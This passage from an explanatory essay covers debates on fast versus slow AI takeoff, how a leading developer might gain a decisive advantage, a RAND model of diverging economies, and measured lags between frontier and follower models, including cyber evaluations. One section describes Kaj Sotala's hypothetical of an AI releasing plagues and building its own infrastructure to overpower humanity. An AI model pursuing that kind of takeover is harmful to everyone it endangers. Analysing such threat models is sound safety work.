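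Christiano said he had no strong view about ingredients, but he claimed that earlier systems could do practically the same thing as the decisive one, only less well. If a system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, one built years earlier could have done so in a month, and that earlier system would have taken off instead.

They also disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. Yudkowsky said that it added very little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go. Christiano thought the jump was worth a few years of progress, and that it happened because Go programming had moved from individual programmers to a large company. It is easy to leap ahead in a field where people have spent little. He said that individual AI projects make big leaps all the time, but that the best ones have already made the easy improvements. He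 expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AI became decisive, which would leave few gaps for one developer to exploit.

Yudkowsky objected that a field can attract plenty of money while little of it goes to the right approach. When DeepMind started on AlphaGo, companies were investing billions in better software, but no other medium-sized team with that much computing power was trying to build a similar system. The Wright brothers spent almost nothing compared with the world's total spending on travelling machines. Yudkowsky drew on the investor Peter Thiel's argument that innovators depend on "secrets", things that people could know but few do. He read Christiano's essay as assuming that there is no such secret on the path to powerful AI. If there is one, a developer might spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else has spent $100 million on it.

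This is a serious difficulty for Christiano, because how crowded a field looks depends on where one draws its boundary. Few people were building heavier-than-air machines when the Wright brothers flew, but many were working on flight if one includes balloons and airships. Christiano answered a similar objection elsewhere by saying that a new approach usually starts out worse than the one it will replace. In a small field nobody may notice the new approach until it overtakes the old one, but in a large field people see it improving and invest heavily in it well before then, as they did with solar power and digital computers. His answer works if the new approach becomes public while it is still inferior. A developer that kept it secret until it had overtaken everything else would surprise its rivals, although Christiano thought such surprises were becoming less common.

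Christiano's argument also requires spending to rise gradually. Yudkowsky thought that an almost-good-enough AI might not persuade a board to commit fully. The money would then arrive only after the first exciting result, and the developer could suddenly train a much larger system. Christiano conceded that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world's spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. He also thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused for a long time to use AI for AI research and then changed their minds.

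Yudkowsky's last objection was that leading companies keep their leads even in industries full of rich competitors. TSMC was ahead of other chipmakers at the time, as Intel had been before it. He asked how Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, could charge a markup that Christiano estimated at tenfold. Christiano replied that the market had been too small to attract rivals, and predicted that Nvidia could not maintain the markup once AI made the market bigger. He admitted that he had lost a similar bet over the previous year, when his shares in other semiconductor companies rose by 50% and Nvidia's rose by 70%.

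Nvidia's net income has since grown enormously, passing $30 billion a quarter by late 2025. Competitors had a strong incentive to compete for those profits, so Nvidia's growth is evidence against the idea that investment quickly erodes a lead. It is weaker evidence against Christiano's forecast for AI developers, because making frontier chips takes huge factories, while Yudkowsky himself accepted that AI might advance through many small innovations that plenty of developers could afford.

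Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to agree on a test because both expected fairly steady progress until very late. According to Astral Codex Ten, they eventually bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school pupils. Yudkowsky thought an early AI win slightly more likely than Christiano did. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores within days of each other. The early date slightly favours Yudkowsky on speed, but the closeness of the two results fits Christiano's view of competition.

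### From a smooth frontier to smooth progress for all

Christiano's investment argument, even if entirely correct, leaves open who builds the weaker AI. The "somebody" who raises $5 billion could be the same developer that raises $10 billion six months later. A slightly worse version would still come first, as Christiano predicts, but one developer would own both. That developer would also have six months of profits to spend on its next system, while its rivals would have nothing comparable.

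The frontier can also rise smoothly while developers progress very unevenly. Suppose four developers all score 10 on some scale of ability, then one gains a point every month and the others stop improving. The frontier rises in a straight line, but after three years the leader has 46 points and everyone else still has 10. The frontier can also rise in fairly small steps while each developer improves in large jumps. This happens if the four take turns releasing a much better model, one every three months, so that each developer improves only once a year.

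Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* asks why Christiano doesn't expect a single winner once some AI is good enough to take off. The author guesses that this is because the runners-up would have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they could defend themselves fairly well and would soon reach the leader's current level, though the leader would be further ahead by then. The author thinks that even Christiano would expect a sudden winner if an AI able to improve itself were dropped into today's world, where nothing else came close to it. On this reading, gradual progress prevents a single winner only if it also produces close rivals.

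For progress to spread across developers, several of them need broadly comparable resources. Christiano comes closer than Hanson to defending this premise. He expects the profits from early systems to attract competing investors, and the most powerful AI to come from large developers that can spend at least hundreds of millions of dollars on compute. If he is right, a tiny team couldn't take over, but the large developers could still have very different budgets, since investors may prefer to back whoever already has the best product. Hanson argues against a takeover by a project with a tiny share of the world's resources, so his argument doesn't cover a developer that owns a fifth of the world's AI compute. He also lists unequal resources among the things that widen a lead.

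This view also requires that ideas leak between developers or be sold. Hanson defends this premise at length, and his account of modules, shared standards and copying depends on it. Christiano mostly assumes it. He expects improvements made by AI systems to resemble ordinary AI research, and so to spread between firms as research does now. If the leading developers stopped publishing and selling their best methods, Hanson's case would lose its main support. Christiano would still have his argument about the frontier, but little reason to think that followers could keep up with the leaders.

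The remaining premise is that a developer with more customers and more compute cannot turn them into a lead that keeps growing. Hanson denies that AI is special in this respect, since better software helps outsiders as well as insiders. But he also believes that most software innovation follows from cheaper hardware, which lets people use good ideas that earlier machines could not run. If that is true, the developer with the most hardware can try those ideas first, and its rivals cannot copy its data centres as easily as its ideas. Christiano argues that pulling ahead is hard when competitors are investing hundreds of billions of dollars, though he allows that it "could still happen".

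Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten, and he has put the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky describes at perhaps 10 to 20%. The other two-thirds of his probability includes slow takeoffs in which a single developer owns most of the advanced AI.

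## The view that gradual progress can still leave rivals behind

A slow takeoff gives followers time to catch up but doesn't guarantee they will. In 2016, the AI researcher Kaj Sotala argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that a sudden leap in general intelligence would be enough to give an AI a decisive strategic advantage, but isn't necessary. The AI only needs some offensive ability that exceeds the defences against it. In his example, an AI becomes good enough at biological warfare to overwhelm medicine, and moderately good at production and logistics. It releases plagues, then uses drone factories it bought legally to build its own infrastructure.

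A small edge could be enough because defenders have to stop every attack. But the attacker also has to survive afterwards, and an AI that runs on electricity from human power stations needs the people who operate them. Sotala was writing about one AI against humanity, so he didn't consider a rival developer with an almost equally good AI. His argument suggests that a modest lead could be dangerous if it includes one crucial ability. It doesn't explain how a developer would keep even a modest lead while progress is gradual and others are trying to catch up.

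### How hoarding could preserve a lead

In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to. He estimated from military history that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough at that pace, and spent much of the essay on how a developer might get one.

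In a toy model of this view, a developer can pull ahead of its rivals without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which people had often said it would need to do. Every developer can use all the public ideas plus the private ones it has hoarded. If there are 1,000 public ideas, and the leader has 100 private ones and the runner-up has 60, the leader can use 1,100 ideas and the runner-up 1,060, even if the leader found only a small part of the total. If having more ideas also makes it easier to find new ones, the leader adds to its hoard faster than the runner-up does, and the gap grows.

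Ideas can escape through leaks or spying, or when they are sold or used in ways that make them easy to copy. Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to become only slightly more common as research sped up, because people would still work in human institutions on much the same internet. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Kokotajlo was not very confident in his forecast, since AI might make spying either easier or harder.

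The Industrial Revolution is an awkward precedent for Kokotajlo's view. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs still got blueprints and expertise past the customs officers. Kokotajlo answers that a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project does. England also had to keep its secrets for decades, whereas an AI developer might need only a few years.

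Kokotajlo imagined that the leading companies would "go quiet" early in the takeoff, after huge investments or nationalisation, and would keep using public research but stop contributing to it. In his scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, and spying, leaks and sales cut this to six months about halfway through. He equated those six months with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, however, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, and the low end is well short of the 30 years he thought a country would have needed.

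The other developers could also unite against the leader and share their research only with one another. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because he believed AI progress comes mostly from a few exceptional people talking face to face. Christiano thought AI progress depended more on compute, energy and data, and expected such a coalition to look much like the ordinary world economy. Kokotajlo replied that such a large group could not keep its discoveries secret from a determined company, which would keep using them while hiding its own. To prevent this, the coalition would have to put a few people in charge, which would make it a single large developer. He expected two or three coalitions of almost equal strength to form. But if he was right, they might keep one another in check, as the great powers did during the Industrial Revolution.

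### Selling against hoarding

Christiano's main objection was that a developer loses money by hoarding its inventions. Companies sell the use of their inventions and spend the money on further ones, so a developer that refuses to sell will end up with less technology than its ordinary competitors. If its technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world just by selling products. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone could get that far through sales, because a company that large would attract attention, and governments would tax or nationalise it or rivals would copy it.

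They also disagreed about compute. Kokotajlo asked whether the developer with the most compute wouldn't pull ahead for as long as its money lasted. Christiano answered that a developer with more compute than all the others combined would be more like a coalition of states than a project. It would already account for a large share of the world's spending, since much of that spending would be on computers by then. If a developer had only a small share of the world's compute, but more than any single rival, and economies of scale made that enough to win, he thought the market must have failed on a gigantic scale. He considered this possible, but thought that anyone who relied on it should explain why it was happening. Kokotajlo replied that he had meant only more compute than any other single developer. He thought DeepMind had the largest compute budget of any AI project in 2019, but only a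 tiny fraction of the world's total. He was not sure whether his argument required the market failure that Christiano described.

Another reader similarly pointed out that a project spending a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo had based his estimate of the necessary lead on powerful countries, which would need far fewer doublings. He answered that income is a poor measure of how close someone is to taking over, and that a large country pulling ahead through AI would also be an example of what he meant.

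Kokotajlo's first reply about the cost of hoarding was that investors can be patient. When he wrote, DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. He saw no reason for AI companies to face 10 to 100 times more pressure to earn money just because research had become that much faster.

But patience may not be enough in a booming economy. Suppose investors give a hoarding developer $20 billion a year, while a competitor starts with the same budget and uses sales revenue to double it every year. After three years the competitor is spending $160 billion a year, and the hoarder's share of their combined spending has fallen from half to a ninth. One reader guessed that AI research might by then absorb at least a tenth of the world's output, which even Google could not finance without selling something. Kokotajlo accepted that a hoarding developer's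 lead would shrink along with its share of the funding.

He then suggested that a government could pay for the hoarding by taxing the whole economy, including the companies that sell AI, and giving the money to a secret project. The project's budget would grow as fast as the economy, and its competitors could not outspend it so easily because their taxes would help fund it. This answers the objection about money better than relying on patient investors does, but it requires a government with a large AI industry to tax. Christiano had already agreed that a major power might pull ahead of the others technologically and eventually win a war against them easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. After this exchange, they disagreed mainly about companies.

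A reader suggested that companies could sell access to an AI service while keeping the methods behind it secret, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo liked this idea, which removes much of the conflict Christiano had described between secrecy and revenue. It works less well if customers can learn from what they buy, for example by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). A rival could also use the service for its own AI research. The reader suggested that the seller might forbid this, but the seller would then lose some income and have to enforce the ban.

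### Kokotajlo's mistake

In his January 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo reported a serious error in his own argument that he thought none of his critics had noticed. He wrote that he had treated a lead measured in ideas as if it were a lead measured in time.

The two measures already come apart when developers keep all their ideas private. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas, the follower has 50, and both double their stock every year:

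| Year | Leader's ideas | Follower's ideas | Gap in ideas | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 1 year |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 1 year |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 1 year |
| 3 | 800 | 400 | 400 | 1 year |

The gap grows from 50 ideas to 400 in three years, but the follower stays one year behind the leader. Hoarding has kept that one-year lead from shrinking but hasn't lengthened it.

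If most ideas are public, the leader's lead in time shrinks as research speeds up. Having 50 secret ideas gives it a one-year lead when the field finds 50 ideas a year, but only about five weeks when the field finds 500 a year. Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader makes only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff is almost as hard as it would have been to stretch a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

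The size of the lasting lead depends on how much of the progress takes place inside the leading developer. Suppose the leader finds a tenth of its new ideas itself and keeps them secret, while the rest are public. A follower that relies on public ideas will eventually have 90% as many ideas as the leader. If both totals double every year, the follower will then be about eight weeks behind, regardless of the original lead. If the leader finds and keeps secret 30% of its new ideas, the lag settles at just over six months. If the totals double every three months instead, these lags fall to about two weeks and seven weeks.

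Kokotajlo still thought that a decisive advantage was likely if one company did 30% of the strategically important research at the beginning of a takeoff lasting several years. In the example above, that company would always have about 43% more ideas than a follower with access only to public ones, whatever the pace of research. One reader asked whether the ability to dominate others depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "maybe", and called his model "a bit janky". He had assumed that it depends on the lead in time, and that the lead needed would shrink as progress accelerated. If it depends on the ratio of ideas instead, faster progress in this example shortens the company's lead in time but doesn't weaken its position.

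The mistake did not affect Kokotajlo's claims about spying. Another reader pointed out that if research speeds up much more than theft and leaks do, a developer can accumulate more ideas before they get out. Kokotajlo said he had been thinking of this all along, but he no longer knew whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads. A leader also has other advantages. It can lobby for regulations that keep newcomers out, it attracts talent and investment because people know it is ahead, and it may get more data from its larger number of users. Kokotajlo thought these advantages would have to be very strong to preserve a long lead when most progress happens elsewhere.

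Kokotajlo recommended leaving his 2019 essay out of the forum's collection of the year's best posts. A reader disagreed, arguing that the correction changed the timing but not the main claim. Kokotajlo agreed that a slow takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage. But he thought the corrected argument came close to the opposite conclusion, because a strong automatic force works against such an advantage to the extent that takeoff is distributed. He still predicted that a decisive advantage is probably more likely in an AI takeoff than it was in earlier accelerations of growth.

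The reader who defended the essay also doubted that ideas form a single stock. Developers start with different strengths and work on different abilities, and early improvements in each ability are easier than later ones. One developer might therefore lead in programming and another in robotics. A developer could have a "tall" advantage (an overwhelming lead in one important ability) without a "broad" advantage (a lead in most of them). A tall advantage in a weapon would come close to Sotala's scenario.

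### A model of rival economies

Kokotajlo's model includes only ideas, so it can't show whether a leader's income and hardware would make up for the ideas it loses to others. In February 2026, the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma published a model that also includes income and hardware. Its leader and follower are countries or blocs, each with its own economy.

Sytsma asks when a temporary head start becomes what he calls a decisive economic advantage. This is a state of competition in which the gaps between the two economies reinforce themselves until the follower has no policy that can restore the balance. It differs from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage because it concerns income, and a richer bloc may be unable or unwilling to dominate the other by force.

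The model in RAND's report follows several gaps between the leader and the follower:

| Gap | What widens it | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology: how good the AI is | Experience from using AI widely; in some runs, AI that speeds up AI research | Imitation and other spillover |
| Deployment: how much work AI does in the economy | Better technology | Imitation, market saturation, lack of hardware |
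| Hardware: the capacity to run AI | Investment out of higher income | The follower's own investment, the spread of supply chains |
| Capital: other equipment and buildings | Higher income | Depreciation |

The model measures each gap as the logarithm of a ratio, so Kokotajlo's two developers with private ideas, whose totals stay at two to one, would count as neither converging nor diverging. The model also leaves out how fast the frontier is moving, so it can show the follower falling further behind in relative terms, but not how many months or years it would need to catch up.

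When hardware is plentiful and the head start is over, whether the follower catches up depends on how the technology gap, x, and the deployment gap, z, change over time. They follow the equations dx/dt = a·x + b·z and dz/dt = c·x − d·z. Here b measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, c measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use, and d is the rate at which the deployment gap closes on its own.

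The most important number is a, the rate at which the technology gap grows or shrinks by itself. If a is −0.14, spillover halves the gap in about five years. If a is positive, the leader's better AI speeds up its research so much that the gap widens even after the follower has copied what it can. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

A gap can also grow when a is negative. Better AI leads to wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. Sytsma calls this cycle a flywheel. It outpaces imitation if b·c is greater than d times the size of a. For example, suppose both gaps would close at a rate of 0.2 a year on their own, so that d times the size of a is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.25, their product is 0.0625 and the follower falls behind. If both are 0.15, their product is 0.0225 and the follower catches up.

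Hardware shortages slow the leader down because it can't use more AI than its machines can run, but they can also protect its lead. A richer bloc can build more data centres, use more AI in them, learn from that use and earn still more, while the follower can't afford to do the same. A follower may therefore match the leader's technology and still fall behind. Sytsma gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that seemed to match the best American models in January 2025 by using its hardware more efficiently. In his view, such gains don't necessarily close the gap in deployment and certainly don't close the gap in infrastructure.

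The speed of investment matters as well, so RAND's model has four cases:

| | Plenty of hardware | Too little hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Investment responds quickly | The circle between technology and deployment decides the outcome, and income gaps open at once | The shortage holds the leader back unless its income soon pays for more hardware |
| Investment responds slowly | The same circle decides the outcome, but income gaps open later | Income, hardware, deployment and technology can gradually reinforce one another |

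Economies can move from one case to another. For example, a leader whose use of AI grows quickly may run out of hardware and then depend on its income to buy more. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment can delay a growing gap but can't stop it.

### What happened in the simulations

Nobody knows the right numbers for such a model, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran it 4,000 times. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each run covered 20 years. In about 21% of the runs, the model's feedback was weak enough for the follower to catch up in the long run. In about 28%, the feedback favoured the leader, but the leader's income was still less than 100 times the follower's at the end. In the remaining 51%, the leader's income had reached at least 100 times the follower's. Starting from equal incomes, the leader's income would have to grow about 26 percentage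 points a year faster than the follower's for 20 years to open a gap that large.

In the middle 28% of runs, the average leader was only about 30% richer than its follower after 20 years. "Divergent" correctly describes where these runs are heading, but the leader hardly dominates within the period the model covers.

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common:

| Head start | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
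|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The size of the head start made almost no difference to whether the economies converged. Between 20% and 24% of runs converged for every combination of head start and investment speed. In this model, the strength of the feedback determines whether the gap grows, and the size of the head start affects how large it becomes within 20 years.

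Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 depended on self-reinforcing research (a positive value of a). Another 80 reached it because the leader reinvested its income in hardware, and only two reached it through the flywheel alone, which usually runs into a hardware shortage. RAND reports that the median time to a 100-fold gap was about ten years with self-reinforcing research, and the fastest runs took about three. Without it, the median was about fourteen and a half years.

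These shares depend on the range of values Sytsma chose for *a*, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the runs had self-reinforcing research from the outset, which the model's equations always make unstable. The outcome could go either way only in the other 38% or so, about 1,500 runs. Slightly more than half of those converged, and only 82, or about one in eighteen, reached a 100-fold gap. RAND's simulations therefore support the claim that a lead can grow without an intelligence explosion, but they give little reason to expect an overwhelming lead within 20 years.

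The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on a guess about how much of the leader's progress spills over to rivals. Sytsma started from an estimate that improvements in AI software now double effective compute every six months, and assumed that automated research would make this four times as fast. He then assumed that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap, and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader after others have copied what they can. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.2, and only about 40% of the runs would begin with self-reinforcing research. Hanson, Christiano and Kokotajlo were arguing about how much rivals can copy, which the model takes as an input.

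### What a follower can do

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. It can try denial, which means limiting the leader's access to advanced chips and making it harder to build more hardware. Or it can try containment, which means using standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. He applied both policies to the runs that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap. The table shows how often they prevented it by year 20:

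| Policy | With self-reinforcing research | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | Under 1% | 10% |
| Medium containment | Under 1% | 15% |
| Strong containment | Under 1% | 19% |

When strong denial did not prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if research was self-reinforcing and almost seven years if it was not.

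These figures partly depend on how large an effect Sytsma assumed for each policy. Medium denial lowers a by 0.04 and strong denial lowers it by 0.06, although a can be as high as 0.50. In most of the runs with self-reinforcing research, a therefore stays positive even under strong denial, and the technology gap keeps reinforcing itself. A policy that slowed the leader's research more sharply would do better in the model, but it is unclear whether any government could carry it out.

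In runs with self-reinforcing research, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps when the follower acted early, about twice as many as when it waited for a fivefold gap. RAND concludes that weak early action is generally better than strong late action, because a smaller gap has had less time to build on itself. The runs without self-reinforcing research fit this rule less well. In those runs, strong denial worked almost as well after a short delay, and at a fivefold gap it prevented 93% of the extreme gaps, compared with 30% for weak denial.

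### From economies to developers

Several of the model's assumptions favour the leader. One is that AI can do any work people can, so a shortage of human workers never limits output, though Sytsma shows that a lasting advantage can also arise without this assumption. The others are that AI systems always do what their operators want, that no alliances or third countries help the follower, and that the rate of imitation stays the same however far ahead the leader gets. Sytsma notes that if imitation became stronger as the gap widened, some gaps that grow without limit in the model would instead settle at a very large size.

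Sytsma built the model for rival economies, and competition between companies differs in ways that could help either the leader or the follower. In the model, a bloc invests in hardware according to its income, so a poorer follower builds less. A company with little income can still buy compute if investors believe in it, and it can hire people who know how the leader's systems work. But a company can also lose all its customers to the leader and close, whereas a national economy that falls behind still has its own workers and home market.

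## How far behind the followers have been, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, the most capable models have come from US developers and have been closed, meaning that outsiders can use them only through a service the developer controls. The best Chinese models and the best open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) have usually been about three to eight months behind. Some of that range reflects real differences between models and between skills, but much of it comes from differences in how people measure the lag.

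### How to measure a lag

People normally measure a lag by how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. They can also forecast how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) used both measures for Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot announced in July 2026. By the first measure, Kimi K3 was about five months behind. By the second, the trend suggested that Chinese developers would need until March 2027 to match Mythos Preview, 11 months after the US developer Anthropic launched it in April 2026.

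Both calculations need a common scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability by finding the values that best fit the actual results. This allows comparison between models that have not all been tested on the same benchmarks. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126 on the index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

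The frontier rises in steps, because developers release new models only every few weeks or months. A follower's score rarely matches an earlier leader's exactly, so anyone measuring a lag has to decide how close two scores must be to count as a tie. That decision can change the measured lag by a year if the frontier has barely risen. In Epoch AI's scores from September 2026, the best model of March 2023 had 126.2 points and the best model of February 2024 had 126.5. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 came out in May 2024 with 124.6. GPT-4 had passed that score almost 14 months earlier. But if a difference of two points counts as a tie, no model released before April 2024 was ahead of DeepSeek-V2, and its lag was only a month.

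The lag also depends on when it is measured, since it grows by a day for every day the follower releases nothing better. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December.

### The main estimates

To compare China with the United States, Epoch AI averaged the lag over every day for which it had scores from both countries, treating scores within one point as equal. When it updated its October 2025 estimate in 2026, it used a more lenient rule for open-weight models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, some of which it keeps private. It evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). Raschka used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company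 that tests AI models.

| Comparison | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models | Average, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models and the frontier | Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
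| GLM-5.2 and the US frontier | June 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 and the US frontier, on Epoch's index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 and the US frontier, on Artificial Analysis's index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed frontier | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |

Chinese models were seven months behind on average and open-weight models only three, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason is that the best open-weight model was not always Chinese. In July 2024, the US company Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which Raschka puts 71 days behind the closed frontier. By December 2026, Chinese open-weight models had overtaken US ones. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, about three months further back than Moonshot's.

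### Why different tests give different lags

There are at least three estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged behind the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as good as US models released two months earlier. DeepSeek's technical paper put it three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. CAISI, which had committed to its benchmarks in advance, found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

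CAISI's results suggest that public tests may understate how far the followers lag, because developers can train their models to do well on them. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software faults, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. GLM-5.2 showed a similar pattern two months later. The gap on PortBench could also mean that Chinese developers had worked less on that skill, but Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and therefore thinks its own estimate of the lag may be too low.

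The mix of skills each index tests explains much of the difference between Kimi K3's two lags. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight in its index to agent tasks and short programming problems, and Kimi K3 was close to the best US models in programming. It was weaker at hard mathematics, where it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. The choice of index also changed the predicted winner when scaling01 extended the trends, with Chinese models overtaking US ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but never on Epoch's.

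Stanford University's AI Index 2026 report called the gap between US and Chinese models "effectively closed". It relied on a ranking in which people see two models' answers to the same question and vote for the one they prefer. The best US model's rating was 2.7% higher than the best Chinese model's. But that percentage means little because the ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would make the percentage smaller without changing how often any model wins.

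The probability of winning a vote is more informative than the percentage lead. If the leader's rating is 1,500, a lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, and under the usual formula people would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Most users would hardly notice the difference, partly because many everyday questions don't need the strongest model. But if the top rating rises by 80 points a year, a 40-point gap amounts to six months. The AI Index measured a small gap in what users prefer, while Epoch AI measured how long followers took to reach the same scores on harder tests.

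### Why eight points counted as four months

Epoch AI's four-month lag for open-weight models looks inconsistent with its other figures. The average gap over the same period was eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI also found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the frontier would take about seven months to rise eight points.

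Most of the difference comes from the lenient rule. Epoch AI resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates the scores each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of these samples, so a model that is probably somewhat worse can still qualify. If Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

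The frontier advances in steps, which could explain the remaining month. A new leading model immediately widens the gap in points, but it does not change the date on which the frontier passed the follower's score. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, about six points below the best closed model. The frontier had passed that score five months earlier, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points. At the average pace, a gap of that size corresponds to between six and seven months, but Kimi K2.6 was still only five months behind.

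Epoch AI recalculates old index scores as new results come in, but these changes don't solve the puzzle. The four-month lag uses scores from May 2026, while the pace of 14 points a year uses scores from September. In the May version, the frontier rose by only about 12 points a year between December 2024 and April 2026, so eight points would have taken about eight months rather than four. The gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 also changed, from 7.8 points in the May version to 10.7 in September's, so dividing a gap from one version by a pace from another is risky.

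### The same lag at a faster pace

The capability gap between developers grows if progress speeds up and the follower's lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that pace, a follower with a seven-month lag would have been 3.5 points behind. At 14 points a year, the same lag leaves it about eight points behind.

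In the September 2026 scores, DeepSeek-V2 was three points behind the best US model when it came out in May 2024, and Kimi K3 was five points behind when it was announced in July 2026. Chinese developers progressed almost as fast as US ones over those 26 months, with the best Chinese score rising by 33 points and the best US score by 35.

Without allowing for ties, the lag fell from 14 months to just over four between those two dates. Much of the 14 months was due to the long pause after GPT-4, so the real improvement was probably smaller. Kokotajlo's corrected model predicts this combination of a shorter lag and a wider capability gap if most ideas are public but the leader keeps some of its new ones secret. Two release days can't confirm the model, though, especially when the gap varies so much between releases. In the same September scores, the gap was almost 11 points in late April 2026,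 about twice its size in July.

### Lags in cyber ability

Followers may be further behind in the skills that matter most to governments. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, found that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for models from January to September 2025.

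The range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, which required a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly in its tests because it did not tune its methods to get the best out of them. CAISI separately found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability matched that of a US model released four months earlier.

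A four-month lag can mean a very large gap in ability. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had ever seen, and GLM-5.2 was being compared with models from before those jumps. Kimi K3's results gave an early indication of how far behind followers still were. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. In a test using 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best US models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

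In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, was six to seven months behind. This is near the top of AISI's range, but the two organisations used different tests, so it doesn't show that the lag had grown since July. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months in a quite different skill, working out from photos how to assemble IKEA furniture.

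### The spread among leading developers

Comparisons between countries hide large differences between developers in the same country. This table gives each developer's best score in the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026. The lag is the time since the frontier first passed that score, with no allowance for ties:

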